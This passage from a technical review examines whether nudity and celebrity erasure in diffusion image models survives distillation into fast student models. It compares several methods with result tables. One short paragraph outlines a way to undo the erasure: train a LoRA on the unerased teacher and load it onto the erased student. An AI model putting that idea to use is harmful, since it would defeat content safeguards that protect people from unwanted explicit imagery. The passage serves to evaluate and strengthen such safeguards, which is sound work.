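### Stable Diffusion 1.5: the erasure carried over

Patel and colleagues erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DUO, the preference method described earlier, and then distilled the result into a latent consistency model. For comparison, they distilled the original model the same way and applied CePU to the student. They used NudeNet to count exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts.

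| Model | Body parts detected | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 291 | 0.317 |
| Erased with DUO | 21 | 0.313 |
| Erased with DUO, then distilled | 20 | 0.303 |
| Distilled without erasure | 290 | 0.302 |
| Distilled, then erased with CePU | 19 | 0.302 |

The student of the erased teacher kept the whole erasure. The three erased models also leave similar content behind, with breasts accounting for 17 to 19 of the detections in each. With counts this small, a difference of one or two could easily be chance, so the results give no reason to prefer erasing before distillation or after it. All three students have nearly the same CLIP score, so distillation affected how well pictures match their prompts more than either edit did.

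Distillation took about 24 hours on four A5000 GPUs, and CePU took about 15 minutes on one, so distillation used nearly 400 times as much GPU time. This favours CePU when a student already exists. If the developer still has to make the student, the 24 hours of distillation are needed whether erasure comes before or after it.

The comparison changes both the erasure method and the order, because DUO edits the teacher and CePU edits the student. Testing DUO in both places would separate the effect of the order from that of the method. In the paper's introduction, Patel and colleagues warn that erasure may not survive distillation and cite work on erased concepts that return. But in their own test it did survive, at least for prompts that mostly don't ask for nudity. They report no results on attack prompts for this student.

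### Flux dev: some of the concept returned

Ziv and Sharif tested three of the four orders with EraseAnything, which they chose because it trains a LoRA they could move between models. They erased nudity from Flux dev and then distilled the edited model with SCFM, erased nudity directly from the already distilled Flux SCFM, and loaded the LoRA trained on Flux dev into Flux SCFM. For SD3.5 Turbo they tried only direct erasure and the transferred LoRA, because repeating its adversarial distillation would have taken too much computation.

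No student became as safe as its erased teacher. On the NSFW-1k prompts, NudeNet flagged 8.2% of pictures from the erased Flux dev and 16.3% from its directly erased student, Flux SCFM. The student distilled from the erased Flux dev also had a higher rate than its teacher. The student with the transferred LoRA came closest to the teacher, so its rate lies between 8.2% and 16.3%. For the SD3.5 pair, the rates were 14.8% for the erased teacher and 29.9% for the directly erased student, and the rate with the transferred LoRA again lies between them.

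A rate above the teacher's does not prove that distillation undid any of the erasure. Flux SCFM was less safe than Flux dev even before any edit (32.8% against 25.6%). EraseAnything left 32% of the teacher's original rate. If the student had inherited the same proportional reduction, it would have ended at

32.8% × (8.2 / 25.6) = 10.5%.

Only a rate above 10.5% would show that part of the erasure did not carry over to the student. For SD3.5 Turbo, the same calculation gives a threshold of 19.7%.

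### What could explain the difference

| | Patel and colleagues | Ziv and Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Flux dev |
| Erasure method | DUO | EraseAnything |
| Left in the teacher | 7% of detections | 32% of the unsafe rate |
| Distillation | latent consistency | SCFM |
| Prompts | I2P | NSFW-1k |
| Unerased student compared with unerased teacher | same number of detections | unsafe rate 28% higher |

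The last row may explain much of the disagreement. Before erasure, Patel and colleagues' student produced no more nudity than its teacher, so a complete transfer of the erasure would give equal counts, and the counts were equal. In the Flux pair, the student would still do worse than its teacher even if the erasure transferred completely.

DUO also left much less of the concept in its teacher than EraseAnything did, which left about a third of the original rate. When little of a concept remains, a faster sampler or stronger guidance has little to amplify. Explicit prompts are well suited to bringing out what remains, whereas I2P prompts might have missed a similar weakness in the Stable Diffusion student.

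The Flux student's guidance scale and step count could have raised its unsafe rate even if distillation preserved the erasure. Ziv and Sharif trained the erasure on Flux dev at a guidance scale of 3.5 but ran the student at 5. The edit may have weakened at the higher scale, as edits trained at a scale of 1 did. The student also takes only four steps, and cutting the erased Flux dev from 50 steps to 16 raised its unsafe rate without any distillation. Running the erased teacher at a guidance scale of 5 and 16 steps would show how much of the gap between teacher and student comes from the sampler settings.

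The returning nudity probably did not come from the training photographs, because Ziv and Sharif had filtered them for unsafe content and SCFM has no discriminator that could reward matching them. But the filter, which removed less than a tenth of the set, probably also removed most captions that mention nudity. The acceleration LoRA would then have had few chances to learn how the erased teacher responds to such prompts, and training would have done little to constrain its effect on them. If this is the cause, the developer could fix it with little effort by adding prompts for the erased concept to the distillation set, along with pictures that the erased teacher generates for them, though neither paper tries this.

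Each experiment covers one teacher, one erasure method, one kind of distillation and one concept, so neither supports a general rule. Patel and colleagues show that erasure can survive distillation completely, and Ziv and Sharif show that a developer cannot assume the student will be as safe as the teacher.

### Loading the teacher's LoRA

The transferred LoRA did better than one that EraseAnything trained on the student. This suggests that the main difficulty is learning the edit on a few-step model. Training on the slow teacher has a cleaner concept direction and covers more noise levels, and the resulting edit then works fairly well on the student. Ziv and Sharif likewise conclude that erasing concepts from few-step models is not inherently impossible.

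Flux SCFM is Flux dev plus a rank-64 acceleration LoRA, so adding the erasure LoRA to it gives the same weights as adding the acceleration LoRA to the erased Flux dev. This combination was the safest of the three Flux students, even though the acceleration LoRA was trained on a model that still generated nudity. Retraining the acceleration LoRA on the erased teacher brought no benefit in this case.

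The choice of erasure method mattered at least as much as the order. Plain ESD, applied directly, left 8.4% on Flux SCFM and 15.0% on SD3.5 Turbo. The transferred EraseAnything LoRA left more than its teachers' 8.2% and 14.8%, so it can improve on ESD by at most 0.3 percentage points. DICE left 5.3% and 3.2%, less than EraseAnything did in any order. Nobody has yet reported results for an ESD or DICE LoRA trained on the teacher and then transferred.

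Gandikota and Bau provide broader evidence that LoRAs can move between slow and fast models. They trained six LoRAs on SDXL and loaded them, without further training, onto four students made with different distillation methods. Four of the LoRAs are Concept Sliders, which adjust an attribute such as a person's age, and the other two impose a drawing style. Gandikota and Bau measured how much each LoRA changed the CLIP score of the pictures. The table, calculated from their results, gives the change on each student as a percentage of the change on SDXL, so 100% means the LoRA worked equally well on both.

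| LoRA | DMD2 | LCM | Turbo | Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 87% | 133% | 93% | 122% |
| Smile | 109% | 99% | 170% | 71% |
| Muscular | 77% | 98% | 113% | 96% |
| Lego | 83% | 81% | 94% | 92% |
| Watercolour | 92% | 86% | 80% | 114% |
| Crayon | 85% | 76% | 90% | 99% |
| Average effect of all six | 87% | 92% | 103% | 100% |

On average the students kept between 87% and 103% of the effect, but individual LoRAs varied more. The smile slider was 1.7 times as strong on SDXL Turbo as on SDXL, and 0.7 times as strong on SDXL-Lightning. This hardly matters for a slider, because the user can adjust it. But an erasure LoRA at 0.7 times its original strength could fail to remove the concept, and one at 1.7 times could damage other pictures. A developer who transfers an erasure LoRA should therefore adjust its scale on each student and measure both the erasure and the damage. None of the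 six LoRAs removes a concept, so the table is only indirect evidence about erasure.

Gandikota and Bau conclude that distillation preserves how a model represents concepts. This can be true even though Ziv and Sharif measured rotated concept directions, because a LoRA changes weights inside the network, while a concept direction is a difference between two outputs. A student can keep the teacher's internal features and still turn them into a finished picture where the teacher would predict a blur. The transferred LoRA's result on SD3.5 Turbo fits this explanation.

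If a LoRA for the slow model works on the student, an attacker could also train a LoRA on the unerased teacher to draw nudity, then load it onto the erased student. The ReFlux attack, which had little effect, trains its LoRA on the erased student. Training on the teacher might work better, as it did for erasure, but Ziv and Sharif did not test it.

### Forgetting during distillation

*Score Forgetting Distillation* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2024) combines erasure and distillation in one training run. The method, SFD, distills a slow noise-predicting teacher into a one-step generator. When prompted with the erased concept's name, the generator learns to produce the teacher's pictures of an anchor, such as "a middle aged man" for "Brad Pitt", so it never learns to imitate the teacher's response to the name itself.

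SFD uses three networks: the frozen teacher, the one-step generator, and a helper that keeps track of what the generator currently draws. Each round of training runs as follows:

1. The generator draws a picture x0 for a prompt, and the program adds noise to get z.
2. The helper trains to recover x0 from z. Its estimate therefore reflects the kind of picture that the generator makes for this prompt.
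3. The teacher estimates the clean picture from the same z, and the program updates the generator to bring the two estimates together.

With a star for the teacher and h for the helper, the loss for a pair of prompts is

L(c₁, c₂) = w‖x̂0\*(z, c₁) − x̂0_h(z, c₂)‖²,

where z comes from a picture that the generator drew for c₂, and w is a weight that depends on the noise level. If the estimates agree at every noise level, the generator's pictures for c₂ follow the same distribution as the teacher's pictures for c₁. Ordinary distillation uses the same prompt in both places. To forget c, SFD gives the teacher the anchor c₀ instead:

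total loss = λL(c′, c′) + μL(c₀, c),

where c′ stands for the prompts to keep, and λ and μ balance preservation against forgetting.

The plain squared distance is a poor training signal in practice. Changing the generator also changes what the helper should predict, and the program ignores this dependence when it computes the gradient. Chen, Zhang and Zhou therefore use an equivalent form of the loss and subtract a multiple of the plain one. With A for the teacher's estimate and B for the helper's, they minimise

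w[(A − B)·(A − x0) − α‖A − B‖²],

with α usually set to 1 or 1.2. All the pictures come from the generator, so no real photograph or discriminator trained on photographs can bring the concept back.

The main measurements come from small models that generate images from class labels. Each method was tested on erasing one class of CIFAR-10 or STL-10, two datasets of small photographs. "Forgotten" is the share of images requested for that class that a classifier does not assign to it.

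| Method | CIFAR-10, forgotten | CIFAR-10, FID | STL-10, forgotten | STL-10, FID | Network passes per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | 98.5% | 7.9 | 97.5% | 26.5 | 1,000 |
| ESD | 91.2% | 12.7 | 92.0% | 39.3 | 2,000 |
| SalUn | 99.96% | 11.3 | 99.3% | 20.8 | 2,000 |
| SFD | 99.6% | 5.4 | 99.0% | 18.8 | 1 |

SalUn is an erasure method that changes only the weights most relevant to the class being erased. SFD forgot the class about as well as SalUn and produced better images in a single pass. Its better FID probably reflects the distillation method more than the forgetting, since SFD also had a better FID than the model retrained without the class. The comparison does not include erasing a model first and distilling it afterwards, so it doesn't show that combining the two stages works better than doing them in turn.

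Chen, Zhang and Zhou also applied SFD to Stable Diffusion and report better results than earlier methods on celebrities and nudity. The prompts to keep need to be chosen carefully there, because the teacher is unerased and the distillation term trains the generator to copy it on every such prompt. If a prompt doesn't mention nudity but leads the teacher to draw it, as many I2P prompts do, the generator will learn to draw it too. Distilling from an erased teacher would reduce this risk, and the loss would allow it, because the formula doesn't require the teacher to be the original model.
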